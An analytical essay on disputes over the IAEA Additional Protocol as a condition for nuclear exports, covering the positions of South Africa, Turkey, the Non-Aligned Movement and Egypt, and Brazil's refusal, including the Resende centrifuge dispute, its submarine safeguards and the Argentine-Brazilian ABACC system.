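At the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2010 review conference, Abdul Minty, South Africa's chief representative in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, called the protocol "an indispensable instrument" for assuring the world that a country has no undeclared nuclear material. In the same statement he called it voluntary. *Nuclear Politics of Denial* (Pretorius, 2013) attributes this position to South Africa's membership of the Non-Aligned Movement. After apartheid, the new government presented itself as a mediator between countries with advanced nuclear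 industries and those without, so it had to be able to defend its votes in the suppliers' group to the movement's other members. Some of them already called the group a cartel. The movement's members had accepted the treaty's safeguards in exchange for access to technology, and now a group that almost none of them belonged to wanted to ask for more.

South Africa took this argument so far that by 2009 it wanted membership of the treaty to be the only condition for these exports, according to Fred McGoldrick's *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology* (2011), a study for Harvard's Belfer Center. McGoldrick understandably finds this surprising. The group's founders created it because they thought the treaty's requirements were too weak, and South Africa had joined on those terms.

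It is less clear how long South Africa had held this view. McGoldrick describes it in 2008 as willing to accept a list of "objective" criteria that included the protocol, whereas Hibbs says it objected to the protocol condition from the outset. The group negotiates in private, so it is hard to tell whether South Africa's position hardened or one of the accounts is wrong.

Commercial plans also mattered, because South Africa has large uranium deposits and wanted to enrich the uranium at home instead of selling it raw. In 2007 it declined to join the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, an American-led scheme in which a few countries would make reactor fuel for the rest. The Mail & Guardian quoted the energy minister, Buyelwa Sonjica, as saying that exporting uranium only to get it back refined would be "in conflict with our national policy". An official in the ministry called it "a sovereignty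 issue" (Oneindia, 2007). American officials answered that nobody was asking a state to give up its rights, but one added that it would make no sense to join the partnership and also develop enrichment.

South Africa already met the protocol condition, so the condition by itself would not have blocked these plans. The ban on sales to newcomers that the United States had pursued until 2008 was a bigger threat, and it gave South Africa reason to resist the idea that suppliers could keep adding terms. South Africa also hoped to become a supplier, and sellers of nuclear technology lose customers when buyers must meet more conditions.

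South Africa had recently taken on extra costs for the sake of non-proliferation. Its SAFARI-1 reactor is one of the main sources of medical isotopes. By 2009 the country had converted the reactor from weapons-usable highly enriched uranium to low-enriched fuel. It then developed a way of making the isotopes from low-enriched uranium too, which raised production costs by about 20 per cent. According to Pretorius, the United States contributed $25 million to the conversion, but South African taxpayers bore most of the cost of the new production method, and the other major producers did not follow.

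### A change of argument in 2011

South Africa could rely on Brazil and Argentina to oppose the condition until the 2008 draft exempted them, which left South Africa to object without them. John Carlson, who had run Australia's safeguards office until 2010, wrote in *Arms Control Today* that South Africa now seemed to be the main obstacle.

In May 2011 Minty gave Pretorius a different reason for the objection. He told her that South Africa objected to the exception for Argentina and Brazil, not to the protocol itself. South African officials thought it hypocritical to demand the protocol from everyone else while excusing two of the group's own members.

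This argument and the earlier one lead to opposite remedies. If the protocol must stay voluntary, the group should drop the condition, but if the problem is the exception, the group should apply the condition to everyone. Both arguments appeal to equal treatment, so South Africa was not simply contradicting itself. The change was also convenient for South Africa, because other members were calling it obstructive and it could now negotiate over wording.

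According to Hibbs (2011), in *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade*, South Africa was the last member to consent, at the June 2011 meeting. By then the drafters had moved the protocol out of the list of criteria for buyers and into a separate paragraph. Hibbs reads the 2008 draft as obliging buyers to have a protocol, and the final text as instructing suppliers to require one. The change would make little difference to a buyer without a protocol, but South Africa could tell other non-aligned states that the text put no new duty on them.

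Negotiators also removed a cut-off year that would have limited the regional alternative to inspection systems that already existed. Pretorius points out that South Africa and Egypt could now, in theory, set up a joint inspection agency and qualify through it, if the IAEA Board approved.

In return, South Africa dropped its demand that treaty membership be enough. The exception for Brazil and Argentina also survived in softer wording, so South Africa got rather little on the complaint Minty had stressed in 2011. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese site that scores countries' nuclear policies, reported after 2023 that South Africa still considers the protocol voluntary.

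### Turkey's objection to terms it could not meet

Turkey's objection was narrower at first. In 2009 it told the group that it could accept the draft's objective criteria, including the one on the protocol, but not the "subjective" ones, under which suppliers would judge whether a buyer's region was stable. It also opposed "black-box" supply, in which the buyer receives a plant it can operate but not copy. Turkey thought suppliers should refuse the technology only to states that had behaved badly.

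Turkey had no control over who its neighbours were, although it could decide whether to sign the protocol. It had no uranium enrichment infrastructure at the time, but it refused to rule out acquiring the technology later (Carnegie Endowment, 2012).

At the June 2010 meeting, Turkey widened its objection to cover any restriction beyond those in the treaty, which would have ruled out the protocol condition too. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Suppliers in New Zealand* (2010), a summary of a discussion held just after the meeting, Hibbs called this an "almost ideological position" and took it as a sign that more talks on restricting the technology would achieve nothing. He was too pessimistic, because Turkey lifted its objection early in 2011 after the drafters cut the subjective criteria. It still had to accept the suppliers' remaining discretion and limits on copying a plant, which it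 had opposed in both years. Turkey therefore seems to have been bargaining hard rather than acting on ideology.

Several wealthy countries with strong non-proliferation records had similar worries. Canada opposed the black-box rule because it wanted to be able to buy centrifuge technology and improve it for the commercial market. Spain and Switzerland wanted full access to the centrifuges of Urenco, a European enrichment company, in case they ever joined it. The Netherlands argued that suppliers should not refuse states in good standing on subjective grounds. All four had brought a protocol into force by 2005. Their objection, and most of Turkey's, was that suppliers wanted to keep restricting buyers that had accepted the inspections.

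### The non-aligned case

The Non-Aligned Movement's position is closer to South Africa's original one. In a working paper for the 2010 review conference, it argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid transferring any peaceful technology on the grounds that it is "sensitive", and requires only that the items come under full-scope safeguards, meaning a comprehensive safeguards agreement. On this reading, a state with such an agreement has already met all the requirements for access, and suppliers who demand a protocol are adding a new one after the terms were agreed.

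The movement also objects that the five nuclear-weapon states seek more inspection of everyone else while keeping and modernising their own arsenals. Article VI of the treaty commits all its members, including those five, to negotiate on disarmament. Minty argued in 2006 that tighter controls on peaceful uses had to go together with verifiable steps towards disarmament. This is a weak argument against the protocol's usefulness, because a hidden weapons programme is dangerous whatever the nuclear-weapon states do with their own warheads. It is stronger as an argument about bargaining, because states that have received little of what they were promised have reason to ask for something before making another concession.

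American officials strengthened these suspicions. In 2004 John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, told a preparatory meeting for the next treaty review that the treaty "provides no right to such sensitive nuclear technologies". President Bush had just proposed offering reliable fuel supplies to states that renounced enrichment. Many non-aligned governments concluded that the protocol condition was part of a plan to limit the fuel cycle to a few countries, and Pretorius considers this a realistic inference.

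The fate of proposals for fuel banks suggests that the terms attached to a benefit mattered a good deal. These banks are reserves of reactor fuel for countries whose normal supplies fail. In 2009 the Non-Aligned Movement told the IAEA Board that no such scheme should discourage states from developing their own fuel cycle, and several of its members delayed a proposed IAEA bank. The Board approved the bank in December 2010 without requiring users to give up enrichment or reprocessing. The United States did ask users of its own reserve to refrain from both.

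Many non-aligned states accept the protocol for themselves. Indonesia has had one in force since 1999 and Cuba since 2004. Jordan has had one since 1998, but when the United States later pressed it to renounce enrichment, the head of its atomic energy commission asked, "Why should we give up our rights?" Bowen listed 57 UN members without a protocol in force in June 2021. IAEA records show that six of them had brought one into force by the end of 2024: Bolivia, Cabo Verde, Guinea-Bissau, São Tomé and Príncipe, Timor-Leste and Zimbabwe. All six belong to the Non-Aligned Movement. None has a power reactor, so fear of losing nuclear trade probably had little to do with their decisions. The count doesn't show what did persuade them, and it is weak evidence about states with large nuclear programmes, whose inspections would be more intrusive and whose refusal matters more.

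### Egypt and Israel

Egypt has no protocol because its government decided to take on no further non-proliferation commitments until other countries address Israel's nuclear programme. Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and does not have to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The protocol is one of the few things Egypt can withhold in protest, and its refusal has little to do with the inspections or the export rules.

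An export condition penalizes Egypt for this protest without doing anything about Israel. Under the 2011 rule, Egypt can still buy reactors but does not qualify for enrichment technology. To illustrate the unfairness South Africa had in mind, Pretorius cites Egypt as a state that keeps its treaty obligations and is in good standing with the IAEA. Supporters of the condition would reply that good standing means less without a protocol, because the agency then has few ways to look for undeclared nuclear work.

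### What the review conferences agreed

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it and try to adopt a final document by consensus. The document they adopted in 2010 encouraged states to conclude protocols but left the decision to each government. Hibbs noted at the time that all 189 parties had stressed that the protocol was voluntary. The document also called for respect for each country's fuel-cycle choices and for an end to "any undue constraints inconsistent with the Treaty".

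The conference ended a month before the suppliers' meeting in New Zealand, so South Africa could cite a text that every other supplier had just accepted. But the text did not settle the dispute. Suppliers can still prefer customers that have a protocol, even if governments are free to refuse one. The members also did not define an "undue" constraint, so a supplier can argue that asking for a protocol is not one.

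No later conference has replaced this wording. In 2015 the United States blocked the final document over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, a long-standing Egyptian cause. In 2022 Russia blocked the final document because it referred to the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine. In May 2026 the United States insisted on criticising Iran's nuclear conduct and Iran refused to accept the criticism, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

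*The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes how the conference president, Do Hung Viet, cut one disputed subject after another from the last draft. Only the paragraph on Iran still had brackets, which mark unsettled text. That paragraph demanded compliance with safeguards obligations and did not name the protocol. Viet decided not to put the draft to the conference, so neither government had to block it in public.

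The failed documents covered the protocol, but it does not appear to have caused any of these failures. The next review conference is due in 2031, so the 2010 compromise will probably remain the members' most recent agreement on the protocol for more than twenty years.

### The suppliers' reply

The non-aligned states appealed to the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Carlson replied that this right covers only peaceful use, so a state must be able to prove that its use is peaceful. Only the protocol makes such proof possible, he argued, so states should not treat it as optional. His argument overstates the law, since the treaty does not require the protocol. It is much stronger as a reason for sellers to be careful, because no treaty member has to sell enrichment technology to a buyer whose undeclared activities nobody can check.

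Suppliers can also argue that verification protects honest buyers. When one country misuses imported technology, exporters tend to tighten the rules for every country. India's 1974 nuclear test led to the creation of the suppliers' group, and the discovery of the Khan smuggling network led to the proposed ban on sales to newcomers, whatever their own record. If inspectors are likely to catch a violation early, exporters have less reason to impose blanket restrictions, and other states are less likely to lose access to trade.

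A shared condition also protects sellers. An exporter that alone insists on the protocol may lose the contract to a less demanding rival. If all exporters insist on it, they share any lost business and the buyer has no other supplier. This makes the condition harder to evade, but it also makes the group look like a cartel to the buyer.

The promise of safer access is not very convincing for enrichment and reprocessing. Hibbs observed in 2011 that members had rarely transferred these technologies willingly since 1978, and then mostly to countries that already had them. Turkey had a protocol in force throughout the dispute, but the rule it finally accepted gave it no assurance that anyone would sell it a plant. The argument is stronger for reactors and fuel, which suppliers do want to sell, but the group has never managed to adopt the condition for those exports.

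## Brazil's refusal of the Additional Protocol

Unlike South Africa and Turkey, Brazil has never accepted the Additional Protocol for itself. Governments of the left and the right have refused it for more than twenty years, giving several reasons, some much better than others. The refusal attracted wide attention in 2004, during a dispute over a uranium enrichment plant.

### The panels at Resende

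The plant is at Resende, about 90 miles west of Rio de Janeiro. The state company Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB) runs it to make fuel for power reactors, using centrifuges that the Brazilian Navy designed and installed. Morrison writes in *Brazil’s Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present* that IAEA inspectors visited the unfinished plant in February and March 2004 and wanted to see the centrifuges in full, but the Brazilians had put up panels that hid both the rotors (the spinning tubes) and the casings around them.

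Brazilian officials admitted covering the centrifuges and said they were protecting proprietary technology. The rotors in the navy's centrifuges reportedly float on electromagnetic bearings, and the government claimed the machines were 25 per cent more efficient than existing ones.

The officials also argued that inspectors could tell, without seeing a centrifuge, whether anyone was diverting uranium. They were partly right. An enrichment plant passes uranium hexafluoride gas through connected groups of centrifuges called cascades. Inspectors can weigh and sample the gas where it enters and leaves, and compare the results with the operator's accounts. But an operator could also run undeclared uranium through the same machines, or rearrange the pipes to enrich the gas further than declared. Inspectors who can see the pipework are more likely to notice, and they can roughly estimate how much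 the plant could produce from the size of the casings.

Both sides could find support in the Quadripartite Agreement, the 1991 safeguards agreement that covers Brazil and Argentina. It limits the IAEA to requesting "only the minimum amount of information and data" it needs and requires the agency to protect technological secrets. But it also gives the agency the right and the obligation to verify that the two countries' nuclear programmes meet safeguards standards. Brazil pointed out that it had already screened the centrifuges from view at a small pilot plant without consequences. Critics replied that an industrial plant handles so much uranium that a diversion could go unnoticed.

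Outside accusations made the dispute worse. An article in *Science* estimated that Resende would be able to produce enough uranium-235 for five or six warheads a year, and warned that Iran could demand the same concessions. Henry Sokolski, a former US defence official, reportedly told a Brazilian newspaper that IAEA officials suspected a link to the Khan smuggling network. David Albright, a physicist and former inspector, alleged that Germans had helped with an earlier centrifuge. If either connection was real, the panels may have concealed where the design came from as well as how it worked. The Brazilian government insisted the technology was entirely its own, and Morrison gives no evidence for the Khan link beyond the reported suspicion.

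The two sides compromised that autumn. Three IAEA officials made a preliminary visit on 19 October, and inspectors returned from 16 to 18 November. On 24 November the science minister, Eduardo Campos, announced that the plant would begin enriching small amounts of uranium by the end of the year. The terms are confidential, but the IAEA reportedly dropped its request for total and unrestricted access, while Brazil made the panels smaller and accepted more checks where gas enters and leaves the cascades. According to one report, inspectors could see pipes and valves but not the other components. If these accounts are right, the IAEA got most of what it needed to track the uranium while Brazil kept its design hidden.

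Inspections at Resende now look fairly routine. In December 2025 ABACC, the joint Argentine-Brazilian agency, trained six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA in procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants. Part of the course took place at Resende, and the navy's technology centre sent speakers.

The Additional Protocol had no legal role in the dispute. Resende was a declared plant, and the IAEA was asking for access under the agreement Brazil already had. The protocol would have made more difference at Aramar, the navy's research centre in São Paulo state, where Morrison and slides from the Brazilian Navy both place a centrifuge factory. A state must declare such a factory under the protocol, and a factory reveals much more about a centrifuge's design than a hall of closed casings does. The factory at Aramar stands alongside plants that the IAEA already inspects, so it might well count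 as part of a nuclear site, where inspectors could ask to enter without any suspicion of wrongdoing. The navy had good reason to dislike this, since it had hidden its centrifuges at Resende.

### From complaint to written policy

Brazil objected to foreign inspection before the Additional Protocol existed. In 1990 its foreign minister, Francisco Rezek, defended staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that foreign controls might hinder the country's nuclear objectives. Brazil joined the treaty in 1998 but did not sign an Additional Protocol. When José Dirceu, who had been President Lula's chief of staff, discussed the protocol in July 2005, he focused on the need for nuclear-weapon states to disarm.

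Lula's government made this link official policy in the National Defence Strategy of December 2008. Diehl and Fujii, in *Brazil’s New National Defense Strategy Calls for Strategic Nuclear Developments*, quote the central sentence, which says Brazil would accept no additions to the treaty that broadened its restrictions "without the nuclear powers having made any progress" on their own disarmament. The sentence does not name the Additional Protocol, but commentators understood it to refer to the protocol. In January 2009 the United States urged Brazil to accept an additional protocol. A week later Brazil opposed the protocol condition at a meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

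Later governments kept the policy. Under President Dilma Rousseff, Brazil's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015) restated it for that year's review conference. Under Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil (2022) called signing a protocol "a voluntary, sovereign decision" in a working paper. With Lula president again, Brazil (2026) told the latest review conference on 5 May that nobody could treat a protocol as a condition for exercising rights under the treaty. In another committee that day, Brazil (2026) described the right to peaceful nuclear energy as "neither conditional nor derivative".

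In the May statement, Brazil also called comprehensive safeguards agreements "the verification standard" under Article III. The EU and Japan use almost the same phrase for a comprehensive agreement plus a protocol. The two sides therefore disagree about what counts as normal as well as what the law requires.

The 2008 policy is a conditional refusal. Brazil has never ruled out signing the protocol if the nuclear-weapon states make enough progress on disarmament, so it can describe itself as waiting. That description fits the "pending this" wording of the suppliers' 2011 rule.

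### Disarmament first

Kassenova (2014) interviewed Brazilian officials, academics and people in the nuclear industry for *An Evolving Identity*, and concluded that Brazil has refused the protocol mainly because it does not want more obligations while the nuclear-weapon states make so little progress on disarmament. The argument dates back to 1998, when the Brazilian Congress approved membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the understanding that other states would take effective measures to end the arms race and eliminate nuclear weapons. In its 2015 report, Brazil added that states that had already given up the nuclear option should not face new restrictions in the name of non-proliferation.

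Arguably, the 2008 condition has already been met. It required "any progress", and in 2010 the United States and Russia signed the New START treaty, which limited their deployed strategic warheads. Brazil did not respond by signing a protocol. It can answer that the nuclear powers have been modernising their arsenals and that New START's term ended in February 2026. But if only Brazil decides what counts as progress, the condition is hard to distinguish from an unconditional refusal.

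A better reply is that most of Brazil's own allies on disarmament have accepted the protocol. At the 2026 review conference, Brazil (2026) aligned itself with the New Agenda Coalition, which campaigns for nuclear disarmament. The other members are Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, and all except Egypt have a protocol in force. Those four evidently do not think that accepting inspections weakens their case for disarmament. The protocol would also reassure Brazil's neighbours, which have no nuclear weapons to give up.

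Even so, this reason is sound in principle, because Brazil may withhold a concession it does not owe. But withholding it has achieved very little as a tactic, since no nuclear-armed state appears to have given up any warheads to win Brazil's signature.

### The constitutional ban

Brazil's 1988 constitution permits nuclear activity only for peaceful purposes and with the approval of Congress. Brazil regularly cites this as evidence of its good faith, as Campos did during the Resende dispute. The ban is legally binding, and Kassenova notes that only a handful of countries have one like it. But an inspector cannot tell from the ban whether everyone is obeying it.

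Brazil's history gives some reason to check. In the late 1970s the military government began a secret enrichment programme alongside the civilian one. José Sarney, president from 1985 to 1990, alleged in 2005 that the military had tried to build a bomb and that he had stopped the work when he took office. José Luiz Santana, a former head of the national nuclear energy commission, replied that the work had continued until 1990, two years after the constitution prohibited it. The government officially maintains that Brazil never developed nuclear weapons, and Kassenova found that Brazilian elites still debate whether it ever tried.

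A country can also amend its constitution. In September 2025 the energy minister, Alexandre Silveira, said that Brazil might one day need nuclear weapons for its defence, according to Army Recognition's *Brazilian minister does not rule out developing nuclear weapons*. He presented this as a subject for long-term debate, not a change of policy, so his remark is weak evidence of a plan to build them. But it suggests that at least one serving minister did not regard the constitutional ban as permanent.

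Brazil's constitutional ban on nuclear weapons work does not justify refusing the protocol. If anything, the ban makes the protocol easier to accept, because a government that has outlawed such work should lose little by letting inspectors look for it.

### Centrifuge secrets

In its 2015 report, Brazil said it had developed enrichment technology by itself and would exercise its right to protect proprietary and commercial information. According to Diehl and Fujii, even INB, the company that operates Resende, has no access to the technology inside its centrifuges, because the navy supplied them as "black boxes".

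An Additional Protocol would let Brazil ask for managed access, which allows a host country to shield secrets as long as inspectors can still answer their question. The Resende settlement was roughly this kind of arrangement, so Brazil has already shown that it can protect a centrifuge design while inspectors do useful work nearby.

Other countries with enrichment plants have been less secretive. *Brazil's Nuclear Submarine* (2017), an article in a Brazilian journal of international politics, describes giving inspectors a full view of the cascades as an "almost universal practice". It also calls the IAEA's record of protecting industrial secrets impressive. The article says the decision is Brazil's, but warns that the pressure and mistrust caused by the screens could outweigh their benefits.

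Most states with enrichment plants have accepted the protocol, but that majority includes the nuclear-weapon states, which do not have to open their whole programmes. Among treaty members without nuclear weapons, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have both enrichment plants and a protocol in force, while Brazil, Argentina and Iran have built enrichment plants and have no protocol in force. This even split is weak evidence of a norm. The German and Dutch examples are a stronger argument for the protocol than the count, because both countries host plants belonging to Urenco, which has valuable designs of its own. If Urenco can operate in countries with a protocol, Brazil needs to explain why its navy's centrifuges are different.

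Brazil's best argument is that a visit to the centrifuge factory could expose its tools, materials and suppliers. The navy could not hide all of these from an inspector trying to find out how many centrifuges it was making. That is a good reason to negotiate detailed arrangements for the factory, but not to reject the whole protocol.

### The navy and its submarine

Brazil's navy has been working towards a nuclear-powered submarine since the late 1970s and developed its centrifuges partly to fuel one. According to the 2022 working paper, the vessel would help protect waters that supply nearly 85 per cent of the country's oil. It would carry only conventional weapons and run on low-enriched uranium.

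Officially, the submarine is no reason to refuse the protocol, but some evidence suggests a connection. Brazil argued correctly in 2022 that its right to use nuclear material for propulsion neither depends on having a protocol nor obliges it to sign one. But at the suppliers' meeting in January 2009, Brazil's representative said it would not accept the new export guidelines if they forced it to put the submarine programme under IAEA safeguards. Diehl and Fujii also single out the navy's enrichment work as something the protocol would open to greater inspection.

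But Brazil's navy already admits inspectors. Brazil describes its naval nuclear plants as the only military facilities in the world under IAEA safeguards. Australia also shows that a country can have both a protocol and a nuclear submarine programme. It has had a protocol in force since 1997 and plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its partnership with the United States and Britain. Australia, however, will receive reactors with the fuel already inside and has promised not to enrich uranium, while Brazil is making its own centrifuges, fuel and reactor and so would have much more to declare.

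The protocol's rules on managed access also do not cover military secrets as such. The permitted grounds for restricting inspectors' access include protecting commercial secrets and information that could help others build nuclear weapons, but the noise a submarine makes or the depth it can reach is neither. Inspectors would have little interest in such details, and in its talks with Brazil about the submarine, the IAEA has offered to protect classified information. Still, this is the best of Brazil's practical objections, and Brazil could reasonably want firm guarantees before signing.

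Kassenova counts the navy's bureaucratic interests among the motives for the submarine, though she thinks the desire for international standing matters most. Morrison quotes the scholar Michael Barletta, who argued that the armed forces tacitly gave up the option of a bomb in exchange for keeping their role in nuclear development. If Barletta is right, a president who signed the protocol against the navy's wishes might upset that bargain.

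### Autonomy after earlier denials

Brazilians often trace their wish for nuclear independence to the difficulty of buying technology abroad. Captain Winderson Scholze, chief of operations at Aramar, said some countries' refusal to sell equipment had delayed the navy's programme and made it more expensive, and that as a result "the country had to develop its own technology". In its 2022 paper, the government called autonomy in this field indispensable to sustainable development.

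The economics of the Resende enrichment plant suggest that Brazil would pay a good deal to have it. Morrison puts the cost of the plant at $180 million and the expected savings on fuel at $10 million to $12 million a year. At that rate, the savings would take 15 to 18 years to cover the construction cost, without counting the cost of running the plant.

However, suppliers had reasons to be wary, because Brazil remained outside the treaty until 1998 and had run a secret enrichment programme. Suppliers also did not refuse everything. The United States supplied Brazil's first power reactor, and West Germany agreed in 1975 to transfer nuclear technology. According to a researcher whom Morrison quotes, Brazil delayed announcing its enrichment success in 1987 so that it could secretly import equipment, including a West German lathe for making centrifuges. A protocol addresses the kind of suspicion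 that made suppliers cautious.

Although Brazil refused the protocol, it still depended on foreign suppliers when Diehl and Fujii wrote. The Canadian company Cameco converted its uranium into gas, and Urenco enriched it. France was to supply some of the submarine's most advanced non-nuclear systems.

Autonomy is therefore a weak justification for refusing inspections, though it helps explain the refusal. Officials who remember the earlier denials have little reason to expect suppliers to reward Brazil for signing, and the 2011 rule contained no promise that they would.

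### Special procedures for submarine fuel

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear weapons but not every military use of nuclear material. Some countries negotiating it wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered ships, so safeguards agreements let a state take fuel for such ships out of ordinary inspection. Critics call this a loophole because a government could divert the fuel while inspectors were not watching it. No state without nuclear weapons has yet used the provision, so Brazil's arrangement could set a precedent. InDepthNews warned in November 2025 that the Brazilian and Australian programmes could encourage South Korea and Japan to follow.

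Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement, which governs the Brazilian case, allows "special procedures" only while nuclear material is in use for propulsion, whether in a submarine or a prototype. Before that, the uranium stays under ordinary safeguards through conversion, enrichment and fuel manufacture. Brazil must identify, as far as possible, the period the procedures will cover, and promise not to use the material for weapons during that period. ABACC would keep records of the material's total quantity and composition.

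The procedures would apply to a land-based prototype reactor and the submarine's reactor. In its 2022 paper, Brazil described them as a customised set of verification measures. They should let the IAEA conclude that nobody has diverted the fuel, without revealing sensitive details of the submarine's technology and operations. Neither side has published the detailed measures.

*Brazil’s Nuclear Submarine* proposes one way to do this:

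- Inspectors watch the crew load the fuel, then seal the reactor vessel and the hatch above it.
- They check the seals whenever the submarine comes in for regular maintenance.
- They are present when the crew opens the reactor to refuel, about every five years.
- They walk to the reactor compartment along a screened route, so that they see nothing else on board.
- They leave no remote monitoring equipment on the submarine, because it would operate while the fuel was propelling the vessel.

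The handling of spent fuel may cause disagreement. Under Article 13, the special procedures should end when the fuel stops propelling the submarine. Brazil's paper describes the spent fuel going into a storage pool and then into dry storage, "whereupon" it would return to ordinary safeguards. Read literally, this would keep the fuel under the special procedures while it was in the pool. Spent fuel contains plutonium, although Brazil has no reprocessing plant to extract it and no plans to build one.

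The fuel's enrichment level also affects the risk. The admiral in charge of the submarine programme told senators in 2014 that the fuel would contain 6 to 8 per cent uranium-235, while Kassenova expected 18 to 19 per cent. Fuel at either level is low-enriched uranium and would need further enrichment for use in a bomb, though the more enriched fuel would need much less. A government that diverted the fuel would therefore need a secret enrichment plant, which inspectors might find under the protocol but could not find through the special procedures.

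*Brazil's Nuclear Submarine* argues that good procedures could give sufficient assurance without the Additional Protocol. This seems right for the submarine's fuel, since seals and records can show whether any is missing, but they cannot show whether a hidden plant exists. Brazil is correct that the submarine and the protocol are legally separate, but in practice the verification done for each would make the other's more convincing.

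The talks have moved slowly. According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), Brazil announced in December 2021 that it wanted to discuss the procedures, and it submitted a proposal on 25 May 2022. That autumn the agency visited the relevant facilities and presented its own outline. The two sides met four more times between May 2023 and November 2024, mainly to discuss the prototype. In September 2024 Brazil provided updated design information for the prototype. Inspectors then tested a way to check the building against that information without seeing sensitive details.

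In its statement on Brazil's naval nuclear propulsion to the IAEA Board in November 2025, Japan acknowledged that the talks had "accelerated". In May 2026 Brazil reported regular consultations with both agencies to develop the procedures, but no final agreement. Once they reach one, the IAEA's director general will send it to the Board "for appropriate action", which leaves some doubt about whether the Board must approve the arrangement or merely consider it. In *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Australia supports this route and opposes any parallel process, fearing that one would expose the IAEA's technical work to political pressure.

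The submarine itself is even further behind. In 2009 the navy hoped to have it ready in 2020. By September 2026 the date had slipped to 2038, and the navy said it needed another $194 million a year (Petrov 2026, *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*). So the negotiators have plenty of time before the submarine needs fuel, though the prototype on land should need it sooner.

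### What suppliers could withhold

The suppliers' 2011 rule restricted exports of enrichment technology, which Brazil already had. The navy had announced in 1987 that it could enrich uranium, and the enrichment plant at Resende opened in 2006. Withholding this technology could at most deny Brazil a better or larger plant, so the rule gave suppliers almost no leverage.

Reactor fuel gave foreign suppliers a little more leverage. Brazil still depended on foreign conversion and enrichment in 2009, although the state fuel company INB hoped to meet the needs of existing and planned reactors by 2014. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Brazil* puts the two operating reactors' share of the country's electricity at only about 2 per cent. Hydropower provides 52 per cent, and construction of a third reactor has repeatedly stalled. Cutting off fuel would have been costly for the operator but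 would not have threatened the national electricity supply. It would also have hurt a civilian programme that the IAEA already inspected, and strengthened the case for expanding the enrichment plant at Resende.

France had more to bargain with, because Brazil's navy badly wanted its help. In December 2008, the same month as the defence strategy, France agreed to help build four conventional submarines and the hull of a nuclear-powered one. Reports valued the deal at €6.7 billion. The agreement excluded help with the reactor. Brazil got the deal without accepting an Additional Protocol, so France evidently did not insist on one. If it had, it might have lost the contract, since Brazil had also considered Russian submarines. Brazil's defence minister said that France's willingness to transfer design technology had decided the matter.

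The cooperation continued in August 2025 with two contracts worth more than €526 million, according to Naval News' *Brazil's nuclear submarine program advances with new contract for Naval Group*. Carmini's (2026) *Programa nuclear de la Marina pasa a liderar las inversiones militares* reports that the navy's nuclear programme became the largest recipient of Brazil's military investment that year.

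France's own protocol has given the IAEA a little information about this cooperation. After reports in March 2024 that France would continue to help with the submarines, the IAEA asked it for any information it had to report under its protocol. France replied that its cooperation concerned the conventional components and that it would keep declaring anything relevant to its obligations. The IAEA can therefore learn something about a Brazilian programme from a supplier's declarations, but only what that supplier provides.

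Suppliers could have put more pressure on Brazil by acting together on fuel, reactor parts and submarine technology. But Brazil could veto a common rule in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which made one unlikely, and the commercial rivalry over the submarines shows how hard it would have been to cooperate without one. Even acting together, suppliers could not have offered Brazil the nuclear disarmament it wanted from the nuclear-armed states, and only the IAEA could settle how to protect the navy's secrets during inspections.

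Brazil still has access to other forms of nuclear cooperation. In September 2026, its nuclear safety regulator signed agreements with its American and Russian counterparts to exchange technical information and experience, according to Petronotícias' *ANSN assina acordos com EUA e Rússia para ampliar cooperação*.

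## The Argentine-Brazilian inspection system as a substitute

Brazil and Argentina can qualify for enrichment exports without an Additional Protocol because they inspect each other's nuclear plants through their joint agency, ABACC. They set up this system six years before the model protocol. Neither belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time, and each wanted assurance that its neighbour was not building a bomb. The system checks declared nuclear material thoroughly, but it gives the IAEA few of the protocol's tools for looking for undeclared activities.

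### How two rivals came to inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil had been planning independent nuclear programmes since the 1940s. Brigagao and Valle Fonrouge write that both wanted nuclear energy to support their industry, and that each suspected the other's intentions as they competed for influence in the River Plate basin. By 1987 both had announced that they could enrich uranium, and neither had put all of its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards.

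The presidents of Argentina and Brazil began to reduce the suspicion between their countries in the 1980s. A 1990 declaration (copy held by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC) lists five earlier joint declarations on nuclear policy, made between 1985 and 1988. Some accompanied presidential visits to sensitive plants. José Sarney of Brazil saw Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina visited Aramar, the Brazilian navy's research centre, in 1988. These visits were a remarkable courtesy between rivals, but they could not verify how much uranium either site held.

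Proper checks followed in November 1990, when the next two presidents, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, met at Foz do Iguaçu on the border. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, they created a common system for accounting for nuclear material, began reciprocal inspections and opened talks with the IAEA. In July 1991 the two countries signed an agreement that bans testing, making or acquiring any nuclear explosive device, and that set up ABACC to run the common system. The ban covers explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, because a device built for that would also work as a bomb. Both governments insisted on keeping the right to nuclear propulsion, which Brazil wanted for its submarine.

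In December 1991 Argentina, Brazil and ABACC signed the Quadripartite Agreement with the IAEA. It took effect in March 1994, a year before Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and four years before Brazil did. Both countries therefore let the IAEA inspect all their declared nuclear material before the treaty required it. This large concession partly explains why officials in both countries dislike being told that they have not done enough.

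The IAEA's *INFCIRC/435/Mod.1* (1997) reproduces letters confirming that the Quadripartite Agreement also satisfied an obligation under a regional treaty. That substitution was easy to justify because the treaty required ordinary IAEA safeguards, which the agreement already provided. The later claim that the Argentine-Brazilian system can substitute for the Additional Protocol is harder to defend, because the protocol exists to add something that ordinary safeguards lack.

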